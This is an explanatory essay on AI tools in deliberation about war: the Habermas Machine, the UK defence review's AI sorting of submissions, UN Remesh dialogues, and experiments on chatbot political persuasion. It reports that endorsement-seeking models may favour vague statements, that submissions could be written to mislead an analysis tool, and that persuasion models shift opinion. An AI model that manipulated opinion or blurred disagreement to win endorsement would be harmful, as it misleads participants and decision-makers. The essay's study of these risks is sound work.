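*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how vague a statement is. Researchers list concrete cases and ask a range of readers whether the statement would allow each one. If x is the average answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the disagreement about that case is 4x(1 − x). Suppose three of five readers think that "help our ally defend itself" allows long-range missiles and two think it doesn't. The score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If all five agree that "air defence only" rules the missiles out, the score is 0. The statement's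 ambiguity is the average score across all the cases.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure of vagueness to statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. In groups that began divided, vaguer statements did not win over opponents. Fewer people strongly agreed with these statements, and more were neutral or agreed only slightly. In four online discussions in Taiwan and Austria, vague statements were no better than clearer ones at attracting support from both camps. These results are mildly reassuring because, if they hold generally, a mediator gains little by being vague.

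But the readers in this analysis were language models. In the one domain where the researchers also asked people, campus rules on free speech, the models' scores and the people's scores had a correlation of only 0.48. Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's creators, also co-wrote the paper, so the test is not fully independent.

A small study points the other way. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 American students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for the policies that attracted the most support. A language model predicted that support by estimating how people interviewed earlier would react. Students who saw only these predictions tended to write vague statements that scored well, while those who could also hear the interviewees' reasons wrote more specific ones. The evidence is weak because a language model also judged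 the quality, but it suggests that simulated voters may accept vague wording that leaves real people lukewarm.

Larger groups could make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very many people might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results. Participants could check the statement at every level, which is an advantage over summarising 1,000 opinions at once.

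A minority's views can also be lost at each level. If six out of ten people could decide the outcome at every level, 216 well-placed people (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the statement for all 1,000. This is very unlikely if organisers seat people at random. The risk is higher if they seat people by region and most of those living near the front line are at a few tables.

The simplest protection is to let the statement record disagreement. Tessler and colleagues accept that a useful result may take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The five people could say that their ally needs protection from air raids, but that two of them would send no weapons and two others would also send long-range missiles. A minister would find that statement harder to misquote. A machine that learned to maximise endorsement might not choose such a statement, so organisers should require one whenever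 the ratings show a split.

### Participants who never meet

Users of the Habermas Machine write to a computer instead of arguing face to face the way members of a citizens' assembly do. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays a more philosophical objection from Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want anyone to steer deliberation towards consensus. A machine that optimises for agreement might therefore undermine the free exchange that is supposed to make agreement worth having.

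Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never interact have little chance to build trust or empathy, which may matter when a group has to live with its decision. They reply that privacy also makes people more candid. This is a reasonable point in wartime, when a soldier's father who wants to negotiate might stay silent in front of patriotic neighbours. But if he writes only to a machine, his neighbours will never hear this view from him, and reading in a group statement that "some members favour talks" is a poor substitute.

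The machine also doesn't save participants much work. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that they still have to read, write and come back, and proposes AI representatives that would deliberate in their place. For a decision about war, using these representatives would remove the last point at which citizens had to consider the arguments for themselves.

A less drastic option is to let people talk and use AI only for the text. Finland's Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption tried this in the winter of 2025. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe the pilot in *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*. It tested generative AI for writing questions to experts and for summarising, prioritising and editing the arguments in the assembly's statement. They evaluated it through observations and surveys of members and facilitators. These methods can show whether members still regarded the statement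 as their own, but finding out what the software had changed would require a second statement that people drafted without it.

Prioritising arguments gives the software more influence than the other tasks do. Editing can weaken an objection, but a model that ranks the risk of escalation eighth out of ten may remove it from the statement. An assembly on defence could let the software tidy the wording while its members rank the arguments.

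### Facts that nobody checks

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all the participants are misinformed, as many Americans were about Iraq's weapons in January 2003, it will report their mistake as common ground.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a citizens' assembly has the same weakness, and that organisers should use the machine as one part of a larger process with expert evidence. This is reasonable, but their own online assembly left the experts out, so the experiments do not show how the machine performs when participants have heard conflicting testimony. In a deliberation about war, the machine would have to combine opinions from people who believed different experts. It might then produce a compromise on a factual question, such as whether a missile can reach the enemy's capital, when only one side can be right.

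Their 2026 reassessment suggests an AI "expert on tap" to answer participants' questions from a set of vetted sources or from the web. They acknowledge that it could silence minority views or lead people to conclusions someone had chosen in advance, especially if it built rapport with them one to one. It would also change the machine's role, because the Habermas Machine collects people's opinions before it writes anything, and an assistant that answers their questions first can influence those opinions.

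## The AI that read submissions to Britain's defence review

In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence used AI to read written submissions about a real decision about the future of the country's armed forces. The Habermas Machine's volunteers had written about questions that no government was about to decide.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, commissioned the Strategic Defence Review in July 2024 and asked three outsiders to lead it: George Robertson, a former defence secretary and head of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign-policy specialist who had advised American presidents. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations, according to *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK Government, 2025), so it mattered whose arguments reached them.

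### Sorting 2.2 million words

In August the government invited military personnel, veterans, politicians, companies and academics to comment through an online portal on propositions about defence. The Spectator gives the deadline as 30 September. According to Army Technology, a trade news site, more than 1,700 people and organisations, including members of the public, sent over 8,000 answers to 23 propositions, totalling about 2.2 million words.

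The "8,000 submissions" Robertson usually spoke of came from far fewer than 8,000 people, because the average respondent answered about five propositions, writing some 275 words on each. Respondents also chose to take part, so a count of their opinions would not show what the public thought.

Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, disclosed the use of AI on 15 October, two weeks after the deadline. He said it was helping the team to "comprehend and analyse" the answers but did not replace human judgment, and that the three reviewers alone decided what to write. When then asked in a parliamentary question whether a person would read every submission in full, Pollard (2024), in *Strategic Defence Review*, replied that the tool helped the team to concentrate on tasks "like detailed reading and discussion", but did not confirm that anyone would read them all in full.

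Robertson gave more detail that December, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Strategic Defence Review* (2024). He said that "a couple of these tools" had sorted the submissions, which would otherwise have taken "years to read", and that the reviewers had read everything from inside the ministry and "quite a substantial number" of the rest. The following July, in the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), he said that the reviewers "had to use artificial intelligence to scrutinise" the submissions.

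A tool that only sorts answers under headings leaves people to read them. If it also scrutinises the answers and picks out the important points, people may never see the rest.

"Years" is also a large exaggeration. At 240 words a minute, one person could read 2.2 million words in about 153 hours, or four working weeks. The reviewers had a secretariat of about 20, who could have split the reading and finished in a day. Even if careful analysis took five times as long as reading, they would have needed only about a week. They had other work, and the expert panels were due to start in October, so they understandably wanted help, but they could have had people read everything.

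Those panels were the main route by which the answers could influence the review. In October and November, 27 panels with more than 150 experts tested the ministry's own responses to the propositions. Robertson said the panels looked at the representations people had made, but neither he nor Pollard said whether the panels saw the original answers or only what the tool produced. The answers averaged about 96,000 words per proposition, so a panel member could have read all the answers on one proposition in a working day. Most of the experts were unpaid and busy, as Hill told the Lords, so some would probably have relied on a digest if they had one.

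### The refusal to name the tool

While the review was under way, Army Technology made a freedom-of-information request with five questions. It reported that the review's secretariat refused to answer three of them, about the tool's name, its owner and the value of the contract. The secretariat wrote that disclosure "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability".

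It cited three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Section 22 covers information that a public body already intends to publish, section 26(1)(b) covers harm to the armed forces' capability, effectiveness or security, and section 43(2) covers harm to commercial interests. Officials must weigh the public interest under all three, and they decided it favoured secrecy.

It is reasonable to withhold the software's name, because a hostile state that knew it could write submissions designed to mislead the software. This consultation had already closed, so the danger would return only if the ministry used the same tool again. Keeping the contract's value secret is harder to justify on security grounds, because it would be of little use to an attacker.

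The secretariat did disclose that the tool ran in a "segregated cloud architecture", isolated from the ministry's other systems and from external networks. This helps protect the submissions from leaks and tampering, but it doesn't make the analysis more accurate.

### Whether Palantir supplied it

The Spectator reported that in the summer of 2024 the government agreed a contract with Palantir, an American data-analytics company, for a program to search the submissions for key words and themes. Official records neither confirm nor rule this out. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025) announces a "follow on" agreement for data analytics to support strategic and operational decisions, but does not mention the review. *Land and Expand*, a legal commentary on the ministry's dealings with the company, discusses contracts from 2022 and 2025 but none from 2024.

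The ministry could have ordered the work under the 2022 contract without announcing a new one. Robertson mentioned a "couple of these tools", so there may also have been a second supplier. Palantir's involvement therefore rests on a press report that the ministry has not confirmed. The Ministry of Defence (2026) offers a redacted copy of the newer contract on request, but that contract began after the review ended, so it may contain nothing about the tool.

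The supplier's identity matters because the review affected what the armed forces would buy. In response, the government promised more than £1 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" to link the armed forces. If Palantir did supply the tool, a company that sells data software to the military helped process evidence about how much such software the military needs. That would not show that the tool favoured its maker, but the review held its human experts to a higher standard of disclosure. It published the panel members' names, and Robertson said they had all had to declare their interests.

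### What an outsider can find out

In June 2025 the ministry was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had published or summarised the findings from the call for evidence. Pollard (2025), in another answer headed *Strategic Defence Review*, replied that the findings had informed the expert panels, whose output was in the review, and did not point to any separate summary. The review's appendix describes how the reviewers worked but does not mention AI.

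Nobody has published evidence that the tool distorted the submissions, but the government has published nothing that would let an outsider check. Suppose 40 people wrote about conscription, with 25 in favour, ten against and five wanting a voluntary scheme instead. A keyword search would find strong interest in conscription. A tool that grouped answers by theme might put the five with the supporters and report 30 in favour. If one of the five found no voluntary scheme in the review, they couldn't tell whether the tool had misfiled their answer, a panel had dismissed it or the reviewers had read it and disagreed. To find out, they would need to compare the original answers with the tool's output.

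An outsider cannot work out how much of the material the tool processed came from the military. The reviewers count about 800 responses from the ministry, the armed forces and veterans among the 8,000. Carns (2025), in a further answer headed *Strategic Defence Review*, describes 800 responses to an internal survey as additional to the call for evidence. These may be the same responses or different ones.

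Even so, any effect on the review as a whole was probably limited. The government had set the budget in advance, at 2.5 per cent of national income, and had committed to AUKUS, the submarine partnership with Australia and the United States, so even a perfect summary of arguments against either would probably have changed little. The reviewers also heard from many contributors by other routes. More than 30 allies and 200 companies sent written contributions, and the reviewers held nearly 50 meetings with senior military figures. If the tool missed a large company's argument, the company could make it again in person.

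A retired nurse in Hull with an unusual idea about civil defence, for example, would have had no such second chance. If the tool made mistakes, they probably mattered most for people like her. Tests on other subjects, such as tariffs, have found that language models capture minority opinions slightly less well than common ones. But the ministry has not disclosed whether its tool was a language model, so those results may not apply.

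### A citizens' panel on military bases

The reviewers also set up a citizens' panel in late 2024, the first for a British defence review, to learn what the public could "reasonably" expect of defence. They took people from "a cross-section of society" to four military sites, including bases of the individual services and the Corsham headquarters of Defence Digital, which runs the ministry's IT. At each site, defence personnel briefed the visitors, answered questions and showed them new equipment.

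Hill told the Lords committee that the organisers had selected people "fairly randomly", asked them about defence before and after the visits, and commissioned polling. The appendix gives neither the number of participants nor their answers. Hill later called the meetings "citizens' assemblies", but they lacked much of what the term implies. In the published accounts, only defence personnel gave briefings, with no independent expert or critic of defence policy, and the panel offered "a range of perspectives" instead of joint recommendations. Germany's assembly had also heard from many government speakers, but alongside a peace campaigner.

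In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), Hill said that the panels took a while to start and that "perhaps we could have done them a little earlier". Barrons told the same hearing that the first draft was finished on 20 December. A panel set up in late 2024 could therefore have had little influence on that draft, though the reviewers revised it until March. Hill's regret was mainly about presentation, since earlier feedback might have helped the reviewers shape the report's launch differently.

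Hill said participants were more interested in the people they met, whose dedication impressed them, than in the equipment. This is believable, but a day with soldiers at their base would probably produce the same reaction whatever the state of the country's defences. The before-and-after answers could show only how people respond to a well-run tour, because there was no control group and participants did not visit anyone who disagreed with the ministry.

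Hill also traced to the panel the idea that Britain was "underinsured" against attack. Participants wanted better insurance but were "a bit reluctant" to spend more on it. Robertson repeated only the first part. He said "we are underinsured" when he opened a debate recorded in the House of Lords' *All 2 Parliamentary debates on 18th Jul 2025* (2025), and he had told MPs in June that the country needed to pay the premium. He was entitled to argue for higher spending. He may also have thought of the comparison himself, since Hill said in June that the panel's view reflected Robertson's. But people can drop reservations from a summary without any help from AI, and anyone who took "underinsured" as the panel's verdict would have missed its doubts about the cost.

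### The promised national conversation

The reviewers called for a "national conversation" on defence, and Starmer's government adopted the idea. Chatham House's *Will the UK's next prime minister finally have a 'national conversation'* (2026) quotes the plan for a "two-year series of public outreach events across the UK", which would explain current threats and future trends. The conversation would also cover the reasons for investing more in defence, the public's role in security, and misinformation. Most of the plan involves the government giving information to the public.

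Some of those involved also said they wanted to win support. Hill told MPs in June 2025 that work to engage people should continue after the launch, "to get them basically supportive of the implementation". In April 2026 the MP Liam Byrne said, in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Societal resilience* (2026), "We are trying to win political consent for some difficult choices." He said that consent would have to last for two or three parliaments.

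The outreach events were slow to appear. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked how many public engagements and private meetings ministers had held as part of the conversation. Pollard (2026) replied in March, in *Defence*, but gave no number and cited speeches by the prime minister and the head of the armed forces at a security conference in Munich. Robertson told the joint committee in April that the government had "not started this conversation". In July the government promised the conversation again in the Defence Investment Plan, which set out military spending, this time calling it a "national conversation campaign".

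By September ministers were describing it as a way to raise awareness. According to UK Defence Journal (2026), Louise Sandher-Jones, by then the armed forces minister, called it a key tool for creating a more informed public and promised a campaign later in the year to "educate households" about emergencies and hostile states. In October the Cabinet Office launched that campaign, Be Ready, which Driscoll (2026), in *Action stations*, describes as preparing people for crises from food shortages to war. Critics thought the launch feeble, according to Politics Home's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026).

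The advice included storing nine litres of water and three days' food. CND's *'Be Ready' won't keep us safe. We need to 'Protest and Survive'* (2026) likened it to Protect and Survive, the government's civil-defence campaign of the 1980s. CND, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, wants people to challenge policies it thinks make war more likely. Its objection shows the limit of a campaign like Be Ready, which tells households how to cope with an attack but doesn't ask them how the country should avoid one.

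None of this is manipulation in itself. A government may warn people about a danger and argue openly for higher spending. But calling it a "conversation" is misleading if people take part expecting their answers to affect policy and no one in government has to consider them.

Some of the same people did want the public to have more say. Hill proposed local meetings, regular polling and further panels, and Robertson argued that it was "not enough" for politicians and experts to announce a threat. Chatham House suggests that including people in decisions could build trust, though it also expects the conversation to help secure approval for higher defence spending. In the plans and ministerial answers up to the end of 2026, the government did not commit to publishing what people said or explaining how it had responded.

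An obvious question to ask them was whether to pay for defence by cutting social welfare, raising taxes or borrowing more. Andy Slaughter, another MP on the joint committee, said that polls showed the public split about evenly on cutting welfare for this purpose. Long-term choices like this suit deliberation. If the government put it to the country, it might receive far more than 8,000 answers, and officials would probably turn to AI again. The secretariat had already cited "future strategy development" as a reason not to name the tool.

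## AI-supported dialogue among people living through war

People in Yemen or Libya could be killed for expressing an opinion about the war. The United Nations has nevertheless held online dialogues in both countries since 2020, using Remesh, a commercial platform typically used for market research. In 2024, during the war in Gaza, Remesh's chief executive, Andrew Konya, and several colleagues used it with Israelis and Palestinians who work for organisations promoting peace and dialogue. Neither project had a control group, so the results show what participants agreed on but not whether the dialogue changed their minds.

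### From a thousand answers to a few statements

A moderator types an open question, such as "What should a ceasefire include?", and all the participants write their answers at the same time. Each person then votes on a sample of other people's answers, either saying whether they agree with one or choosing between two. They also see what share of the group agrees with their own answer. The moderator sees the results live and can add a question. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dialogue usually has about ten open questions and takes each participant 15 to 60 minutes.

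Participants don't have time to vote on every answer. If 1,000 people each write one answer, there are about a million possible votes, and a person who votes on 20 answers has covered 2 per cent of them. The software predicts the remaining votes from patterns in the votes it has. Suppose people who want Sana'a airport reopened also tend to support prisoner exchanges. If a participant voted for reopening the airport and never saw the answer about prisoners, the software will probably count them as supporting exchanges. These predictions are least reliable for people whose opinions don't fit the usual pattern.

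The organiser then has to decide which answers represent common ground. An average can hide a deep division, as in this example with two statements and two sides.

| Statement | Side A agrees | Side B agrees | Average of the two sides | All votes, with 80 people from A and 20 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% |
| Second | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The averages are only five points apart, but most of side B rejects the first statement, while most people on both sides accept the second. If side A has more participants, a simple count even puts the first statement ahead. Konya and colleagues therefore ranked each statement s by its support on the side that liked it least:

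score(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. The first statement scores 30 and the second 65, no matter how many people each side sends.

They also used a method from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to misleading posts. It models each vote as

predicted vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

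The first two terms measure how readily people in general, and this person in particular, agree with statements. The term iₛ is the statement's general appeal, and fₚ · fₛ measures how well its slant matches the person's own. In the table, the first statement has a general appeal of about 60 and a slant of 30 points either way, while the second has a general appeal of 65 and no slant. The researchers added this method because the simple minimum can discard a good statement when the software wrongly predicts that one small subgroup would reject it.

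Next, a model from the GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in the selected answers and wrote up each one, keeping participants' own words where it could. People from every side reviewed the drafts, and all participants then voted on all the final statements, whereas the Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts by simulated election. Because no predicted votes counted at this stage, a bad prediction could remove a popular idea early on but couldn't make an unpopular one look popular.

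### The UN's dialogues in Yemen and Libya

On 8 and 9 June 2020, the office of Martin Griffiths, then the UN envoy for Yemen, held three hours of live, AI-supported discussion with over 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian aid. The office's own account, *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, calls this the first use of the technology by an active UN mediation. The dialogue was in Yemeni Arabic and a third of participants were women, according to *AI & PEACEMAKING*, a set of online notes. Only representatives of civil society and non-governmental organisations could take part, as Wählisch and Kufus (2025), who both used to work for the UN, explain in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*.

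Participants supported a return to peace talks, and an "overwhelming majority" worried about Covid-19. The envoy's office gave no percentages for each warring side, so outsiders can't tell whether Houthi and government supporters agreed. Griffiths said such consultations would inform the UN's proposals, but his office's account doesn't name any proposal that changed.

Two participants told OSESGY that they valued the anonymity. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page because the internet was slow. Muna Luqman, who founded a Yemeni charity, types fast, but the dialogue still moved on before she could submit answers to most of the open questions. Open answers are the main advantage of such a tool over an ordinary survey, and a session that moves too fast loses much of that advantage.

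In Libya, the UN invited the general public. Stephanie Williams, who led the UN's mediation there, held five sessions over five months, mainly with young people. On 17 January 2021, 1,000 people took part, most in Libya and the rest abroad. According to the UN mission's announcement, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (UNSMIL, 2021), all of them supported the October 2020 ceasefire, 76 per cent wanted national elections in December 2021 and 69 per cent wanted a unified interim government first. Sessions lasted up to 90 minutes, and only about half of those who signed on in Libya were still writing answers at the end, according to a news report carried by Chitral News.

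The 76 per cent figure has the weakness the table illustrates. If 90 per cent of 700 participants from western Libya wanted elections, but only 43 per cent of 300 from the east did, the total would still be 76 per cent. Remesh can adjust for unequal numbers, but the mission's announcement doesn't say whether the results were adjusted and gives no regional figures. The participants were also self-selected, yet the results were presented at ceasefire negotiations as the "mass opinion of the public", according to EnterpriseAM, a regional newsletter.

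Williams used the dialogues openly to influence the negotiations. Wählisch and Kufus report that she passed the findings to the negotiating parties and described them to the UN Security Council. She told Costa (2025), in *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, that the dialogues helped counter the claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections. Helena Puig Larrauri, who introduces *Peace in the digital age* (2025), a magazine issue from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, thinks they helped put pressure on Libya's political class. However, the elections did not take place that December, and Libyans were still asking for them in surveys that ended in April 2026, according to UNSMIL's *Have Your Say Public Survey Results*.

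The UN also had a stake in what the summaries included. Libya Herald's *Libyans fear obstructive status quo, want elections, end of transition* (2021) noted that the mission's account of the January dialogue contained no criticism of the UN, which Libyans often attacked fiercely on social media. Participants may have been friendlier to the UN than other Libyans were, or the mission may have left the criticism out.

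### Common ground between Israelis and Palestinians

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organisations. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides, because having only two, Israeli and Palestinian, might have marginalised the last group. Each side first held its own dialogue, with around 100 participants across the three. About 120 people then joined a dialogue among all three sides.

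In the separate dialogues, people named the "red lines" they would not cross themselves and those they would not accept the other side crossing. One of the main red lines for Israeli Jews was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, some feared that this red line would stop anyone from discussing why the attack happened. The group agreed that calling the attack morally right was unacceptable but explaining its causes was acceptable. People worked out this distinction by talking to each other, and it made the later dialogue easier.

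The separate dialogues were in Hebrew or Arabic, and the joint one added English. In blind comparisons, native speakers preferred statements the language model wrote from instructions and examples in their own language. During the live joint dialogue, Google Translate translated every answer into the other languages, and nobody checked the translations before people voted. Native speakers reviewed the final statements, but some differences remained. One demand is for a "comprehensive solution" in English, a long-term one in Hebrew, and one that is both in Arabic. A comprehensive solution might have to settle the claims of Palestinian refugees, while a long-term one need not, so people reading different versions may have voted for slightly different things.

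The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Konya and colleagues published only the support on the least favourable side. These are some of the results:

| Statement | Support on the least favourable side |
|---|---|
| Recognise the right of both peoples to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society and NGOs in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
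| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| End the occupation and the expansion of settlements | 84% |

People involved had expected far less agreement, because relations between the peacebuilders had become so strained. The demand participants ranked as most important, the ceasefire and hostage release, is also specific enough that a government could clearly comply with it or refuse.

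Other statements were vaguer. Luke Thorburn, one of the researchers, acknowledges in ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation* that ranking by agreement across sides can favour vague wording, and he sees signs of this in the values and visions from the separate dialogues. People can endorse "Recognise both sides' trauma" or the right to self-determination without agreeing on a border or on where each people would exercise that right.

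The bigger risk is that someone will quote these figures as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general, perhaps in a headline saying "92 per cent of Israelis and Palestinians want a ceasefire". That would be false, because all the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and the researchers say they don't represent the wider populations. People who saw no partner for peace on the other side had little reason to belong to peacebuilding organisations. The 94 per cent support for including civil society and NGOs is also unsurprising, since it came from people who work in civil society.

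The researchers withheld most of the results, including all figures for individual sides, so that nobody could use them to cause further division. This is a sensible precaution in a war, but it makes the project hard to check. The published statements don't show how many topics ended in disagreement or how many participants each side had. If one side had 25 participants, one changed vote would move its figure by four percentage points.

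ALLMEP turned the demands into a joint letter to use in its briefings and advocacy. Its *The People's Peace Summit* later welcomed the inclusion of civil society in the New York Declaration, a diplomatic statement that 142 countries supported, but didn't credit the AI dialogue. The peacebuilders had long campaigned for civil society to have a role, so the letter may have made little difference.

### Reprisals, infiltration and missing people

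Libyan women who spoke in public faced extreme danger. In July 2019 masked men abducted the member of parliament Seham Sergiwa after she criticised the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a military commander, on television. Nobody has seen her since. Attackers shot and killed the activist Hanan al-Barassi in Benghazi in November 2020, during the UN's political talks. Fake Facebook pages targeted the women delegates to those talks, and one woman withdrew. Williams doesn't link any of these attacks to the digital dialogues, but the attacks show why participants would want to remain anonymous.

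Wählisch and Kufus say that in the dialogues they ran, the organisers stored no phone numbers or internet addresses, only general details such as participants' demographic groups. This limits the damage if someone steals the data. It doesn't protect a participant whose phone is searched at a checkpoint, and enough general details combined can still identify a person.

In early 2025 CMI, a Finnish peace foundation, used a WhatsApp chatbot to ask 150 young people in Yemen about a plan for the country's future. Kufus (2026), in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*, reports that CMI recorded participants' gender, age, location and political party, but not their names. Two genders, 17 governorates and seven political groups make 238 possible combinations even before counting age, so many of the 150 participants probably had a combination that no one else shared. Party officials had nominated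 the participants, and about 60 per cent of the answers were voice messages, in which a colleague could recognise the speaker. CMI let only a few of its staff see the raw data, but a leak would expose people who thought they were anonymous.

Governments and armed groups can also join a dialogue to spy on it. Wählisch and Kufus recount that units linked to Myanmar's military infiltrated activists' online forums and used participants' data to retaliate against them. Others might join to distort the result. Libya's mediation was an obvious target, since Williams says that a network linked to the Russian warlord Yevgeny Prigozhin ran a large disinformation campaign against it. The Next Web's *UN will use AI to learn what people want from peace deals* (2020) reports that, while preparing its first dialogues, the UN planned warning systems for suspicious behaviour.

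Ranking statements by their support on the least favourable side makes infiltration easier in one respect, because a few impostors can sharply lower support on a small side. Suppose 120 people take part and 90 per cent of every side supports a statement, including 18 of the 20 people on the smallest side. If five impostors claimed to belong to that side and voted against the statement, its support there would fall to 72 per cent, while its support among all participants would fall only to 86 per cent. ALLMEP had some protection because it recruited through a network of organisations that knew one another. An open invitation like Libya's offers much less.

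Checking identities more strictly would keep impostors out, but it would also create the list of names that participants have most reason to fear.

The live dialogues needed an internet connection at a set time, which excludes much of the rural population in a poor country at war. CMI's consultation let people reply by voice whenever they had a signal, and 94 per cent completed all ten questions. But Kufus acknowledges that the consultation still missed rural people with poor connections, and that having parties nominate participants favoured the politically connected.

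Women can also be underrepresented. In results from UNSMIL (2026), they appear to make up only 21 per cent of the 1,000 people in a live digital dialogue, compared with half of the 1,500 people in a random telephone survey. The UN used its surveys to inform a dialogue of about 120 Libyans that made its final recommendations in June 2026, according to UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans*. Telephone surveys are a good check on an online dialogue, because if the answers differed greatly, mediators would know not to treat the online group as the public. For future projects, Konya and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which a varied group develops statements online and a representative sample votes on them by telephone or in person.

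Most of these accounts come from people who ran the dialogues or worked for the organisations behind them. Ali Altiok, a doctoral student who interviewed participants in Libya and Yemen, was more critical. *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking* reports Altiok's preliminary findings that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy concerns and violated the principle of doing no harm. The first finding fits what participants in Yemen said about their connections. The last is more serious, but the summary of the 2023 talk doesn't describe a particular case of harm.

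CMI's consultation did handle disagreement well. Although 77 per cent of the young Yemenis liked the plan overall, the report said openly that they were split almost evenly on whether national reconciliation was still possible. Staff also compared the software's categories with the original answers and found that the software sometimes confused "federalism" with "decentralisation". Disputes over federalism had helped wreck Yemen's national dialogue a decade earlier, so a mediator who relied on the uncorrected categories could have misread one of the main issues in the conflict.

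### A proposal for Ukraine

*AI-Powered Digital Democracy During Wartime*, a 2026 personal blog post by Kovalchuk, considers whether similar tools could help Ukrainians decide how to end their war with Russia. Kovalchuk opposes using AI to run a national vote on peace terms, partly because Ukrainians abroad would help decide how long others must live with the fighting. But Kovalchuk suggests that the government could use AI to learn what people think without making them say it publicly, since many fear being called unpatriotic. The post also suggests that the Habermas Machine could help Ukrainians inside and outside the country look for common ground, though none of these ideas has been tried.

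The proposal doesn't say who would run the system. Ukrainians already use Diia, a government app, for public services and some opinion polls. It could keep out Russian impostors by checking identities, but a person who favours giving up territory might fear that the government could see their answer. An anonymous website would ease that fear but couldn't check identities to keep impostors out. An independent organisation could check that people are eligible and give each of them a single-use code without recording who received which code, though people would still have to trust the organisation.

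Kovalchuk uses conscription to show how easily a government can lose trust, but doesn't suggest that citizens deliberate about who should fight. Ukraine's digital ministry refused to send call-up papers through Diia because it feared that people would stop trusting the app for everything else. A man avoiding the draft would be especially unlikely to explain why on a government app, so a discussion there would probably miss some of the people conscription affects most.

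The choice of groups would also be contentious. Kovalchuk guesses that people in Ukraine may want a quicker peace and those abroad a longer war, but cites no survey to support this. Organisers could test the guess by reporting the two groups separately. That would still leave out people living under Russian occupation, who might lose their country in a settlement and could face arrest for discussing one online. There is also a strong case for reporting soldiers' views separately. If 65 per cent of civilians in every region supported a peace plan but only 30 per cent of soldiers did, the plan would appear to have broad support when organisers grouped people by region, but to be deeply divisive when they counted soldiers as a separate group.

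## Experiments on AI persuasion in political conversations

The UN and the Middle East peacebuilders used AI to collect opinions about a war. Researchers have also used language models to change opinions, usually by instructing a model to argue for one side in a private text chat. These experiments are much larger and better controlled than the wartime dialogues, but nearly all concern domestic politics. Only one small experiment tested arguments for and against higher defence spending.

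### How far one conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the average shift was 15.2 points. Some of the 707 issues concerned foreign policy and defence, but these averages combine them with other subjects, such as housing and health care.

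The effects varied more in elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two main candidates and measured people's preference between them on a 100-point scale. After the chats, people who had talked to models that backed different candidates were 2.9 points further apart in the United States (2,306 participants), 10.0 in Canada (1,530) and 9.9 in Poland (2,118). Each group moved about half that far on average, because the models pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

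Americans had probably made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. On a less familiar question, a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among 193 people without extreme starting views. Many Americans also had no firm view on defending Taiwan, so their opinions on it may be easier to change than their presidential votes.

AI isn't always more persuasive than older methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher arguing for a pro-immigration policy and found no difference immediately or five weeks later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, Hackenburg and colleagues, with an exceptionally large sample, found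 that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models with this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values were less effective than that simple instruction. When Lin and colleagues told their models not to use facts, the models lost most of their effect, which fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

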